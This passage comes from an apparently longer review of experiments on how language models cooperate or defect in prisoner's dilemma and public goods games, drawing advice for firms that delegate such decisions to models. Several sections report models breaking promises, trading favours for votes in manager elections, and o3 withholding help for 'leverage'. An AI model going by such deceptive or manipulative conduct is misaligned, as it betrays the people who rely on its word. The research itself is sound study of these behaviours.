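| Ministral 14B | 37.5 | 48.3 | 24.1 | Models and scripts |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 49.4 | 70.7 | 7.4 | Models and scripts |

The rates for the larger models have margins of error of 6 to 10 points, so we can't reliably rank the four large Claude models. The gap between them and GPT-5 Nano is far too large to be due to chance.

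Low cooperation does not indicate incompetence, since the same models scored similarly in games that require coordination or several steps of reasoning about an opponent. Affonso also found no link between how often a model cooperates and how much it demands when two players each claim a share of a fixed sum. The models asked for between 32% and 51% of the sum. A weak link is still possible, because the Claude models were at the low end of that range.

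Affonso compares these rates with the 37% that people average in one-shot games, but the models played repeated games, in which people cooperate more. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), people cooperated in 56.1% of decisions with a fixed partner and 28.5% when partners changed. Compared with the 56.1% rate, which is a better baseline, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-4.1 seem about as cooperative as people, and the large Claude models seem somewhat more cooperative instead of twice as cooperative. The comparison is rough because the payoffs and opponents differ between the two experiments.

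### Changes from one version to the next

Affonso reports that cooperation fell across generations at OpenAI and rose at Google. This is true of the small models. Cooperation rates fell from 50.3% to 38.5% to 6.3% for OpenAI's Mini models and from 15.1% to 1.5% for its Nano models, while Google's Flash models rose from 8.3% to 28.5% to 56.8%.

The larger models do not follow either trend. Among OpenAI's, cooperation fell from 53.7% in GPT-4.1 to 23.0% in GPT-5.3, then rose to 48.4% in GPT-5.4. The small difference between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 could be due to chance. Affonso describes GPT-5.4 as a partial recovery from the collapse in the GPT-5 Mini and Nano models, but those are much smaller and faced different opponents. GPT-5.3 is a better comparison, and GPT-5.4's cooperation rate was about 25 points higher. At Google, cooperation fell from 56.2% in Gemini 3 Pro to 35.7% in Gemini 3.1 Pro.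 Cooperation in Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus models barely changed between versions 4.5 and 4.6.

The rates in Affonso's paper are safer to quote than the ratios. Affonso warns that a firm moving from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini would get a model that defects 33 times more often. But the paper's own figures show defection rising from about 50% of decisions to about 94%, which is less than double. Dividing GPT-4o Mini's cooperation rate by GPT-5 Nano's gives 33.

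Affonso also concludes that a model's developer predicts cooperation better than its size or generation does. This is true of Anthropic, whose six models all have cooperation rates of 39% or above. Knowing the developer helps little with OpenAI's models, which range from 1.5% to 53.7%, or Google's, which range from 8.3% to 56.8%.

### The last round

Affonso's prompt includes the number of rounds, so a model playing for points has a reason to defect in the tenth and last round. The models responded in three ways.

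| Model | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 | 55.6 | 56.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100 | 64.8 | 56.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 | 58.9 | 58.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 60.9 | 32.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9 | 54.1 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.5 | 30.4 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.7 | 47.1 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.4 | 1.3 | 0.5 |

Three of the large Claude models cooperated about as often in round 10, the last round, as in round 9. The Gemini 3 Pro models and GPT-4.1 cooperated with some of their opponents through round 9 and then stopped almost completely. GPT-5 Nano hardly cooperated in any round. Claude Sonnet 4.5's cooperation fell by nearly half in round 10, so it does not fit any of these groups well.

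Claude Opus 4.6's figure of 57% probably reflects a consistent response to its opponents' previous moves rather than wavering. It cooperated about 93% of the time after an opponent had cooperated and about 5% after one had defected, which would produce 57% if six in ten opponents cooperated in round 9. The model seems to have kept cooperating with nearly everyone who was still cooperating, regardless of the approaching end.

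Affonso suggests that these models cooperate for its own sake, since their written reasoning mentions fairness and mutual benefit even in round 10. Affonso acknowledges that the data also fit a simpler explanation, that the models fail to apply backward induction when the choice is about cooperation. The two explanations call for different remedies, because a reminder that this is the last round would change the behaviour of a model that had not taken this into account, but not of one that cooperates for the sake of fairness.

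*Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* independently confirms that current models differ in how they end a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 played 20 rounds against scripted partners, and their behaviour ranged from cooperating to the end to systematically defecting in the last round. The same models cooperated almost uniformly in a harmony game, so those that defected at the end of the prisoner's dilemma were not defecting indiscriminately.

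The difference matters most to the two firms if they agree on a pilot of fixed length. A delegate that behaves like Claude Opus 4.6 would share in the final quarter, which would leave its own firm 2 worse off. One that behaves like Gemini 3 Pro would withhold, and the other firm would not receive the 5 it expected from the last exchange.

### How models answer cooperation and defection

Most models that cooperate do so conditionally. Affonso sorts the models into types using the two middle columns of the long table. Strict reciprocators usually cooperate after the other player has cooperated and rarely after a defection. They include every Claude model, Qwen 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.4. Grudge-holders, including the Gemini 3 models, do the same but forgive less than 3% of the time. GPT-5 Nano, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash are unconditional defectors. Moderate and weak reciprocators fall between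 these types, and GPT-5.3 is one of the weak ones.

Strict reciprocators and grudge-holders differ only slightly. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated after about 5 of 181 defections and Claude Opus 4.6 after about 8 of 179, which is no evidence of a difference. The evidence is strong for the small models, since Gemini 3 Flash cooperated after about 6 of 1,875 defections and Claude Haiku 4.5 after about 121 of 2,370.

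Even the higher of these rates offers little protection against accidents. Affonso argues that forgiving 4% to 9% of defections stops two players from getting stuck in mutual defection. If each forgives 4.5% of the time, the chance that at least one of them cooperates in a given round is about 9%. They would wait about eleven rounds on average for that to happen, longer than the whole game. Two firms using such delegates would need another way to recover from a missed report.

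Unlike the other models, Llama 3.3 70B cooperated more often after its opponent defected (22.2%) than after its opponent cooperated (14.3%), so an opponent could do better by defecting. Pal and colleagues had found the same model highly cooperative, but their cooperative option was always labelled L and always came first. When Affonso randomized both the letters and their order, the high cooperation disappeared, which suggests that the layout of the question accounted for much of Llama's earlier score.

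Layout alone can't explain Llama's 20% cooperation rate under randomization, because a model that simply preferred one letter or position would cooperate about half the time. According to Affonso's supplementary notes, the letter standing for cooperation could change from one round to the next. A history written in letters would then mislead a model that copied letters without checking the payoffs, which might explain the reversal.

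### Why the same models defect in one-shot games

Tewolde and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash both with and without reasoning. Every model played itself and every other model three times. Players got 2 points each if both cooperated and 1 each if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 3 and the cooperator got nothing. The prompt gave each model the objective of maximizing its total points.

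In this game, each cooperative move lowers the player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2. The average payoff across all players is therefore 1 plus the share of cooperative moves. In the one-shot game it was 1.10, so about 10% of moves were cooperative. GPT-4o made most of these, cooperating about half the time. The newer models almost always defected, and only a few of their explanations, all from Gemini, appealed to trust or the common good.

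Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, repeated the one-shot test on nine models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and Grok 4.20. Again, all except GPT-4o defected essentially every time.

Repetition explains most of the difference between these results and Affonso's. Tewolde and colleagues also had the same six players meet repeatedly, with an 80% chance of another round, and kept the sentence about maximizing points. The average payoff rose to 1.77. By the same arithmetic, 77% of moves were cooperative, with each round weighted by its chance of taking place. Because the players were otherwise unchanged, this is better evidence of the effect of repetition than any comparison between separate papers. The models gave self-interested reasons for cooperating, as one would expect of players who know the other side can retaliate.

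The models cooperated 86% of the time when the chance of another round (δ) was changed to 70%, and 84% when it was changed to 90%. This lack of a pattern is reasonable because all three settings favor cooperation. With these payoffs, a cooperative equilibrium exists whenever δ is at least 0.5, and cooperation is risk-dominant when δ is above two thirds. A test at δ = 0.3, below both thresholds, would have been more informative.

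The goal instruction was present in both the one-shot and repeated games, so it cannot explain why models defected in the former and cooperated in the latter. It also isn't necessary for one-shot defection, since Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and GPT-5 defected in every one-shot trial when Pal and colleagues left it out. It could still explain part of Affonso's results, especially the Claude models' behaviour in the last round, where a model told to maximize its points has no reason to cooperate. Affonso planned to vary the stated goal but did not do so at scale.

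Reasoning, in which a model writes out a long chain of thought before it answers, made little difference to cooperation in three models. Gemini 3 Flash defected in the one-shot games with or without it. In Affonso's repeated games, switching it on changed the cooperation rates of Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash by 2 percentage points or less. Earlier studies had attributed selfish play to training models to reason this way.

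### The effect of the other player

Part of the variation in Affonso's table comes from the opponents each model faced. Claude Opus 4.6 has a cooperation rate of 71.5% and Claude Haiku 4.5 has a rate of 39.8%, which Affonso takes as a sign that Anthropic's more capable models are more cooperative. But Opus played only against scripted strategies, while Haiku also played against habitual defectors such as GPT-5 Nano. The opponent had cooperated in 72% of the rounds Opus was responding to, compared with 50% for Haiku.

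One can estimate how much this matters by combining Haiku's own responses with the opponents Opus faced:

0.72 × 68.5% + 0.28 × 5.1% ≈ 51%

With the opponents each model actually faced, the same calculation gives 37% for Haiku and 68% for Opus. About 14 of the 31 points between them therefore come from differences in their opponents. This estimate is rough because a scripted opponent's moves partly depend on how the model treats it. A firm reading such a table should look at the conditional columns first, because its partner will not behave like the average opponent in someone else's test.

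Older models reacted strongly to their opponents too. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, the partner's actual behavior had the largest effect on whether Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o cooperated. The partner's supposed reputation also had an effect, which was nearly as large for GPT-4o. Averaged over these models and a human comparison group, cooperation was 58.5% with partners described as cooperative and 33.4% with those described as competitive. The descriptions supposedly came from a questionnaire and were unrelated to how the partner then played. A line about the other firm in a briefing note could have a similar effect on a model's advice.

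Even the one-shot result changes when a model is told that the other player is similar to it. Kundu and colleagues gave nine models a score from 0% to 100% for how similar they were to their opponent. Six of them always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80% but went back to always defecting at higher scores, which is hard to justify on any theory.

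The example of the two firms shows the reasoning behind the switch. Suppose Firm A treats a score of s as the probability that Firm B will make the same choice. Sharing then has an expected payoff of 3s − 2(1 − s) and withholding has 5(1 − s), so sharing is better when s is above 70%. Philosophers call this evidential decision theory, because Firm A treats its own choice as evidence about Firm B's. Causal decision theorists reject the argument because Firm A's choice doesn't affect Firm B's.

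The causal view is the sounder basis for advising two companies that make their decisions separately. The argument for cooperating with a similar player is stronger when both sides have handed the decision to copies of one model with the same instructions. But Kundu and colleagues found that Gemini and Claude also responded to similarity scores that were pure noise, so a model's willingness to cooperate because of similarity isn't evidence that similarity is a good reason to cooperate.

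Some small models barely distinguish between fixed and changing partners. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, people cooperated half as often when their partners kept changing. Of the five open models in the same experiment, Qwen cooperated in every round under both conditions, and Gemma only dropped from 93% to 88%. Phi cooperated more with changing partners (50%) than with a fixed one (28%), the opposite of what people did. A firm that runs a small model on its own computers for confidentiality cannot assume that the model will behave like the large commercial ones.

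### What remains unexplained

Differences in the game and the opponents do not explain several large gaps between models. GPT-5.4 cooperated about twice as often as GPT-5.3 against the same scripted strategies and under the same prompt. Gemini 3.1 Pro cooperated less than Gemini 3 Pro, also with the same strategies and prompt. Changes in training are presumably responsible, but the developers have not published enough for outsiders to identify them. Affonso attributes the Claude models' consistency to Anthropic's method of training models on written principles, but acknowledges that the data cannot establish the cause.

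GPT-5 Nano cooperated in 2.4% of first rounds, whereas the full GPT-5 cooperated until the last round in Pal and colleagues' ten-round games. Both prompts announced the length of the game, so a known ending cannot alone explain the difference. The small GPT-5 models may apply the argument for defecting in a one-shot game to every round, or they may use backward induction from the last round to the first. Testing them with an uncertain ending would help distinguish these explanations, since only backward induction needs a known last round.

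In the simplest case, the one-shot game, GPT-4o never cooperated in Pal and colleagues' study but cooperated about half the time in Tewolde and colleagues' study. The difference is probably due to the answer format. Pal and colleagues asked for a single letter, while Tewolde and colleagues asked for a probability for each option and then drew the move at random from those probabilities. When asked for probabilities, GPT-4o sometimes identified defecting as the dominant move but still split its probabilities to "stay unpredictable", which is useful in poker but not in a game with a dominant move.

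None of these experiments includes a model released in autumn 2026, and developers have since replaced the models that were tested. The findings most likely to last are about how the game's structure affects play, above all that recent models defect when there are no future rounds and often cooperate when there are. Cooperation rates for named models are more likely to go out of date. They changed so much and so irregularly between neighbouring versions that extending a trend to the current model would be a guess.

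### Cooperation and success

Neither a high nor a low cooperation rate guarantees a good result for the principal. Tournaments measure results more directly because they count points. Payne and Alloui-Cros, of King's College London and Oxford, entered models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic alongside classic strategies such as tit-for-tat and grim trigger. In their evolutionary tournaments, players that scored well had more copies in the next phase. The researchers also varied the chance that a match would end after each round.

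The models were generally competitive with their opponents. Google's models exploited cooperative opponents and punished defectors, while Anthropic's model was the quickest to restore cooperation after a defection. OpenAI's models kept cooperating even against hostile opponents, and scored badly there as a result. Payne and Alloui-Cros describe these styles as distinctive and persistent. Affonso later found that the small GPT-5 models almost always defect and that the Gemini 3 models cooperate with cooperative partners until the game nears its end, which suggests that the styles don't persist.

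The two firms' payoffs show why the population matters so much. Take δ = 0.8, so that a relationship lasts five rounds on average, and suppose a share q of potential partners play tit-for-tat while the rest always withhold. The expected totals are:

| Strategy | Against tit-for-tat | Against always withhold | Better than always withholding when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 15 | −2 | q > 1/6 |
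| Always share | 15 | −10 | q > 1/2 |
| Always withhold | 5 | 0 | – |

A firm that reciprocates needs only one in six of its partners to reciprocate before it does better than a firm that always withholds. A firm that always shares needs more than half of its partners to reciprocate, although both firms cooperate equally often with cooperative partners.

Tewolde and colleagues ran a similar evolutionary calculation on their six players. They began with equal shares and repeatedly increased the share of whichever models earned more than average. In the one-shot game, this eliminated the little cooperation there was. GPT-4o would earn 0.47 a game against the resulting population of defectors, while a player that always defected would earn 1. In the repeated game, the same procedure raised the average payoff from 1.77 to 1.98, almost the maximum for mutual cooperation.

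The repeated game also produced no clear winner. Before any selection, the six players' average payoffs ranged only from 1.70 to 1.82, and with three trials per pairing, much of that spread could be chance. A firm expecting a long relationship would therefore gain little by picking the top-ranked model, and more by making sure that the model it uses reciprocates and can recover from a mistake.

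## How models behave in groups that share a common pot

Tit-for-tat works between two firms because retaliation hurts only the firm that withheld first, but in a group it hurts everyone else. In the four-player game from the first section, every token in the pot pays 0.4 to each player. Suppose one player keeps its 20 tokens and another then keeps its own 20 in protest. The protest costs the free-rider 8 tokens, but it also costs 8 to each of the two players who did nothing wrong, and they may then stop contributing too.

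Fining only the free-rider avoids this, but another player has to pay to impose the fine. Suppose a player can spend 1 token to take 3 from another. Free-riding gains a player 12 tokens, so the fine must be more than 12 to make it unprofitable, which costs the punisher a little over 4. If the free-rider contributes from then on, every other player gains 8 tokens a round, including those who spent nothing on the fine. Each player would therefore rather let someone else punish, which economists call a second-order dilemma.

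Some models that cooperate in pairs cooperate less in groups. In the repeated games that Tewolde and colleagues ran, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often defected in the first round of a three-player public goods game. The models cited their own payoff in about 90% of their explanations in that game, and mentioned influencing the other players in comparatively few.

### A choice between two institutions

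*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models would pay to enforce cooperation. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds of a game that Gürerk and colleagues had designed for people. Each round has three steps.

1. Each player joins one of two institutions, only one of which allows sanctions.
2. Each player receives 20 tokens and decides how many to put into its institution's pot. The pot grows by a factor of 1.6, and the institution's members share it equally.
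3. Each player receives another 20 tokens. Members of the sanctioning institution can spend these on each other. One token either adds 1 to another member's payoff or takes away 3. Players keep whatever they don't spend.

If everyone contributes everything and nobody punishes, each player earns 52 a round. If nobody contributes, each earns 40. Players saw what everyone had contributed in recent rounds, but the program renumbered them every round, so nobody could single out a repeat offender. The prompt set no goal, but it showed players their rank in earlier rounds, which may have suggested a contest.

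In the table, free-riding means contributing 5 tokens or fewer. The figures for o1-preview and o3-mini (high) each come from one game, and those for the other models each come from five.

| Model | Mean contribution | Chose sanctions (%) | Free-riding (%) | Earned per round | Contributions over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 99.6 | 0 | 46.8 | High or rising |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 58.9 | 0 | 41.4 | High or rising |
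| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98.5 | 0 | 45.7 | High or rising |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5 | 0 | 48.1 | High or rising |
| o3-mini (high) | 12.6 | 70.5 | 29.5 | 37.0 | Unstable |
| o3-mini (medium) | 11.1 | 100 | 0 | 41.5 | Flat |
| o3-mini (low) | 9.3 | 42.9 | 7.2 | 43.7 | Flat |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 47.6 | 51.4 | 43.5 | Unstable |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0 | 69.3 | 39.8 | Falling to zero |

The first four models are not reasoning models. The rest are OpenAI reasoning models, and each contributed less than any of the first four. Llama contributed about as much as the people in the original experiment, who averaged 18.3.

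Free-riding describes the behavior of o1-mini and o1-preview better than that of o3-mini. At low and medium reasoning effort, o3-mini gave about 10 tokens round after round, whatever the others did. Its contributions rose with reasoning effort, from 9.3 at low to 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high. They should have fallen if reasoning itself caused free-riding, although the figure for high effort comes from one game.

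Models that contributed more did not always earn more. Each contributed token adds 0.6 to the group's total, so o3-mini (high) should have averaged about 47.5 tokens a round. It earned 37, less than players get when nobody contributes. Punishment must explain the loss, because each token spent on it destroys 4, while rewards only move tokens between players. GPT-4o almost never punished and earned the most. The people in Gürerk and colleagues' experiment punished more often than they rewarded, while every model did the reverse.

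The models' explanations differed as much as their contributions. When deciding how much to give, the four conventional models mentioned encouraging cooperation 91.5% of the time, compared with 28.1% for o1-mini. But o1-mini did not follow its incentives closely. When Piedrahita and colleagues raised the multiplier to 2.5, which increases the return on each contributed token, its contributions fell from 27% of its tokens to 7%. When they retold the game as a community project, its free-riding fell from 69% of the time to 46%. They tested each variation in only one game.

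### Adding reasoning to a model

In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) first tested the effect of reasoning by changing how GPT-4o reasoned. This is a cleaner test than comparing GPT-4o with o1-mini, because the two models differ in other ways too. GPT-4o played a one-shot public goods game with three other players. Each player had 100 points to contribute or keep, and the pot was doubled and split equally, so a player who contributed ended up with 50 fewer points than if they had kept them. The prompt set no goal and described trust and future interaction as uncertain.

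GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 trials. When it had to write out five or six steps of reasoning first, its cooperation rate fell by about 60%, and with fifteen steps it was 33%. Asking it to reflect on its first answer and respond again had a similar effect. These results are the best evidence that reasoning itself can reduce cooperation. However, GPT-4o wrote its own list of steps, and in the example that Li and Shirado describe, the last step was to "consider uncertainty and ensure self-interest". The prompt did not include that instruction, so the reasoning may have reduced cooperation partly by introducing a selfish goal.

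Li and Shirado then compared four pairs of models, with 100 trials of each game. The table gives the number of cooperative choices.

| Without reasoning → with reasoning | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods game |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 95 → 16 | 96 → 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 96 → 3 | 100 → 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 3 → 0 | 23 → 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet → the same with extended thinking | 100 → 96 | 99 → 93 |

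Cooperation fell with reasoning in every pair, though DeepSeek-V3 mostly defected even without it. Only the Claude row compares a model with itself, and there cooperation in the public goods game fell by just 6 points. In the other rows, the developer had trained the two models differently, so the large drops may come from the training. The cooperative choice was also always listed first, as Option A, which could have inflated the cooperation scores of models that answered without reasoning.

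Reasoning had no consistent effect on how often models punished. In one game, a player could spend 6 points to take 30 from someone who had taken points from a third party. GPT-4o did so in 98 trials and the reasoning model o1 in 59, but DeepSeek-R1, also a reasoning model, punished slightly more often than DeepSeek-V3.

In the last experiment, GPT-4o and o1 played ten rounds in groups of four, in every possible mix. Groups of only GPT-4o kept cooperating at a very high rate, while groups of only o1 stayed at around 20%. In groups with two of each, GPT-4o began at 95% and o1 at 20%. GPT-4o then became less cooperative and o1 became more cooperative, and the group's overall rate fell from 57.5% to below 50%. o1 earned more than GPT-4o within mixed groups by free-riding, but groups with more o1 players earned less.

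The size of that loss is doubtful. Li and Shirado report average earnings of 3,932 points for all-GPT-4o groups and 740 for all-o1 groups, a ratio of more than five to one. Under the payoffs in their published prompt, full cooperation pays 200 points a round and no cooperation pays 100, so the ratio cannot exceed two to one.

### Does reasoning make models selfish?

These two papers are the main support for the claim that it does. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) adds a case in which models lost nothing by helping others. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, still withheld help to gain an advantage, and its written thoughts contained 373 uses of terms such as "leverage" and "bargaining position". GPT-4.1 mini rarely withheld anything on purpose but did badly because it wasn't competent enough at the task.

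Some newer models defect without reasoning, which weakens the claim linking reasoning to defection. Gemini 3 Flash did so in Tewolde and colleagues' one-shot games with its reasoning switched off. They also count Qwen3-30B as an example, but this is weaker evidence because their prompt asked the model to reason before answering. Affonso found that a model's developer explained more of the variation in cooperation than reasoning did, although this is mostly due to Anthropic's models. Reasoning also made almost no difference to cooperation in the two models that Affonso tested with and without it.

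How often GPT-4o contributes depends heavily on the prompt. It contributed 96% of the time in Li and Shirado's game but only about 20% of the time in Tewolde and colleagues' one-shot version. In both games a contributor got back half of what it gave, but Tewolde and colleagues asked for reasoning and told the model to maximize its own points.

Both sets of results make sense if reasoning mainly helps a model find the choice that serves its goal. The goal comes from the prompt or, if the prompt gives none, from training. In a one-shot game about points, o1 apparently treated its own points as the goal and reasoned that it should defect. Newer models may reach the same answer without reasoning first. Tewolde and colleagues speculate that this happens because developers now train all their models on written reasoning, including those that answer directly. Claude 3.7 could reason at length and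 still contribute if its training had not taught it to put its own points first. Such differences in training would also explain why a model's behavior depends on its developer.

If this is right, reasoning should make models more cooperative when cooperating is in their interest. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* provides some evidence for this. Only the reasoning models always cooperated in a harmony game, and they responded more strongly to how their partner played. They were also newer, however, so reasoning may not be the only cause.

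The explanation fits o1-mini less well. Its groups earned about 8 fewer tokens a round than GPT-4o's, so its selfish reasoning did not even raise its own earnings. It seems to have applied the one-shot argument to a game in which cooperation could have earned it more. A model that makes this mistake gives bad advice even to a selfish user. To guard against this, it is better to tell the model whose payoff counts and how long the relationship will last, then check that it uses both facts. Choosing a model that doesn't reason is a poor safeguard.

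### When free-riding gains almost nothing

*Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* ran public goods experiments that varied how much a player gains by free-riding. It used FAIRGAME, a program for running games between language models. Three players each decided whether to contribute 10 points, and they knew that there would be ten rounds. Contributions were multiplied by 1.1, 2.0 or 2.9 and split equally among the players. A player who contributes loses a net 6.3 points at the lowest multiplier, 3.3 at the middle one and 0.3 at the highest. A purely selfish player in a one-shot game would therefore keep the 10 points in all three cases.

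Claude 3.5 Haiku, Mistral Large and GPT-4o all contributed more when the multiplier was higher, which makes sense for a player that gives some weight to the other players' payoffs. Cooperation began at roughly 40% to 60% and fell towards the end, more steeply when the prompt was in Vietnamese than in English. By the last rounds, all three players usually kept their points.

An instruction about personality could override all of this. When the prompt described the players as selfish, Claude contributed about 2% of the time, Mistral about 1% and GPT-4o never. With only eight runs per setting, these differences are too small to support the paper's interpretation of Claude's 2% as a sign that its training resists selfish instructions. For a firm, this means that all three models would free-ride if told to.

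### Playing against a copy

If several firms in a clearing house use the same model, its copies will play each other. Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, tested whether telling a model this changes how much it contributes. In their first two studies, two models played 20 rounds. Each model received 10 points per round, and contributions were multiplied by 1.6. The prompt said that the opponent was either "another AI agent" or the model itself. The second statement was false, because GPT-4o played Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick played Qwen3 235B.

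Each player's prompt also included an instruction to prioritize the common good, an instruction to prioritize its own payoff, or neither. The table covers games in which both players had the same instruction, and shows how the average contribution changed when models were told they were playing themselves. Each figure compares two sets of 100 games.

| Model | Common good, study 1 | Own payoff, study 1 | Common good, study 2 | Own payoff, study 2 |
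|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −2.3 | +3.0 | −0.5 | +0.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.4 | +3.3 | −0.3 | +0.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −1.1 | +2.0 | +0.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen3 235B | −2.8 | +2.6 | −0.1 | −0.6 |

A plausible reason for the increases among selfish players in study 1 is that a player that expects its copy to make the same choice gets back 1.6 points for each point it contributes, instead of 0.8. It is harder to see why a player that cares about the common good would give less to a copy of itself.

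Study 2 used reworded prompts that no longer asked for reasoning or repeated the rules and the opponent's name every round. The effects shrank, and several changed direction. The table gives little support for Long and Teplica's claim that the effects largely carried over. The repeated reminders may have caused part of the original effect, since Claude sometimes remarked on them and in one game counted seven.

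In the third study, four real copies of a model played together. Claude Sonnet 4 gave up to 2.5 points more when it was told this and had instructions to serve the common good, the opposite of its response in study 1. Seven of the study's twelve comparisons were statistically significant, none of them involving GPT-4o. *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026) measured how similar the models actually were instead of relying on labels, and found more cooperation when similar models played together. Its players also saw each other's reasoning after each round of the public goods game, which would help similar models to coordinate. The evidence doesn't settle whether naming the other player raises or lowers contributions, so firms that share a model should test the exact arrangement they plan to use.

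### Groups with a manager

A group can avoid the second-order dilemma by making one member responsible for enforcement. Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, using 20-round games with five players, 20 tokens per player each round and a multiplier of 1.6. They told each model to maximize its own earnings. Without a manager or any communication, groups of identical models behaved as follows.

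| Model | Rounds with any contribution (%) | Mean contribution out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 10.0 |
| GPT-4o | 99.7 | 10.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96 | 12.0 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 64 | 8.4 |
| Grok 3 | 16 | 1.5 |
| Qwen Plus | 0 | 0 |

Seyedin and colleagues count any contribution above zero as cooperation, so Claude gets a perfect score even though it keeps half its tokens. The scores are also unstable. Gemini's cooperation rate was 96% in this experiment but 55.5% in another that appears to have used the same conditions. Each condition had only five trials, so only the large differences deserve much weight.

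Even without a manager, public messages raised the average cooperation rate from 59% to 92% and Claude's mean contribution from 10 tokens to 20. Private messages alone raised the rate only to 70%, and Gemini did worse with them than with no communication. Qwen broke about a third of its promises to contribute when all messages were public.

The manager saw what each player gave and could spend tokens to take away or add three times as many. With any kind of manager, Grok's cooperation rate rose from 16% to 100%. Qwen's rose from 0% to between 56% and 76%, although the model kept breaking promises.

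Mixed groups with an elected manager cooperated at least 99% of the time. Without a manager, four copies of Claude kept one Qwen contributing, but when a group included both Qwen and Grok, those two gradually cut their contributions towards zero. GPT-4o had less influence on o1 in Li and Shirado's mixed groups, perhaps because the players in that study could not communicate.

Telling the models that the other players were human, or revealing which models they were, made almost no difference to cooperation. Seyedin and colleagues conclude that institutions matter and beliefs about opponents do not. But they tested this in groups with an elected manager, where most models already cooperated close to 100% of the time, so beliefs could hardly have raised cooperation further.

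Elections did little to hold managers to account. Groups of identical models never replaced their manager in 27 elections, and mixed groups replaced theirs in 4 of 48. Claude and Qwen privately offered favors for votes even when the manager had no salary. Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok began doing so when the job came with a salary of 5 tokens a round. The parties kept only 18% of the deals the researchers could trace.

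The most cooperative players were not always the best managers. Grok rarely contributed when left alone, but groups earned nearly as much under it as under Claude, the best manager overall. GPT-4o contributed reliably as a player but seldom used its powers as a manager, and it ranked fifth of the six managers. A clearing house that wants a model to enforce its rules should test the model in that job, because a model's cooperation rate as a player is a poor predictor of how well it will manage.

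## Testing whether the wording changes the answer

An analyst at Firm A asks a model whether to share incident records with "our long-standing partner", and the model recommends sharing. A colleague asks the same question about "our main competitor", with the same payoffs, and the model recommends withholding. The change could be reasonable or a serious fault, depending on whether the two phrases implied different facts about the game.

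### Two kinds of sensitivity

A story can contain relevant information. A long-standing partner will probably still be there next quarter, so the phrase suggests a high continuation probability (δ). If "partner" implies a δ of 0.8 and "competitor" a δ of 0.2, the two values fall on either side of the firms' threshold of 0.4, and a good adviser should give different answers.

Other changes leave the game the same. For example, writing $50,000 as 0.05 million dollars doesn't change what either firm stands to gain. If the model's answer changes anyway, at least one of the two answers is wrong.

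People respond to wording too. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes an experiment by Liberman and colleagues in which more people cooperated in a prisoner's dilemma when it was called the "Community Game" than when it was called the "Wall Street Game". The name may have worked partly as a hint about how the other player was likely to respond to it, which matters to people who cooperate only if they expect others to. According to the same review, framing often shifts language models' choices in the same direction as people's, but not to the same degree.

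A user can tell the two kinds of sensitivity apart by stating the payoffs, the horizon and the goal in the prompt, and then changing only the words. For the two firms, the prompt would give all four outcomes and an 80% chance of another quarter. It would say that each firm sees what the other sent, that Firm B has so far shared whenever Firm A did, and that the aim is to maximize Firm A's total over the whole relationship. The user would ask about the partner and the competitor with these facts included, and again with them left out.

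If the gap between the model's answers to the two stories closes once the prompt states the facts, the model was using the story to fill in what the prompt had omitted. If the gap remains, either the wording itself is changing the answer or the story still implies something unstated, such as what other firms will think. In the latter case, the tester can add the missing fact and try again. A model that always recommends withholding would pass this test too, so the tester should also check that a large enough change in δ changes the answer.

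A model can also respond far too strongly to real information about the game. Pal and colleagues point out that in Akata and colleagues' tests, GPT-4 defected in every round once the prompt gave a chance of the game ending, even a very small one. A 1% chance of the game ending, for example, is hardly a reason to defect.

### Nine added sentences

Pal and colleagues ran the cleanest experiment on the wording of the goal. They asked their five questions about the repeated prisoner's dilemma again, each time adding one sentence to the prompt and changing nothing else. The table gives the percentage of cooperative answers across all five questions, with each percentage based on 250 answers.

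| Added sentence | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 45 | 40 | 71 | 76 |
| "Exploit the other agent as much as possible." | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| "Try to get more points than the other agent." | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 40 |
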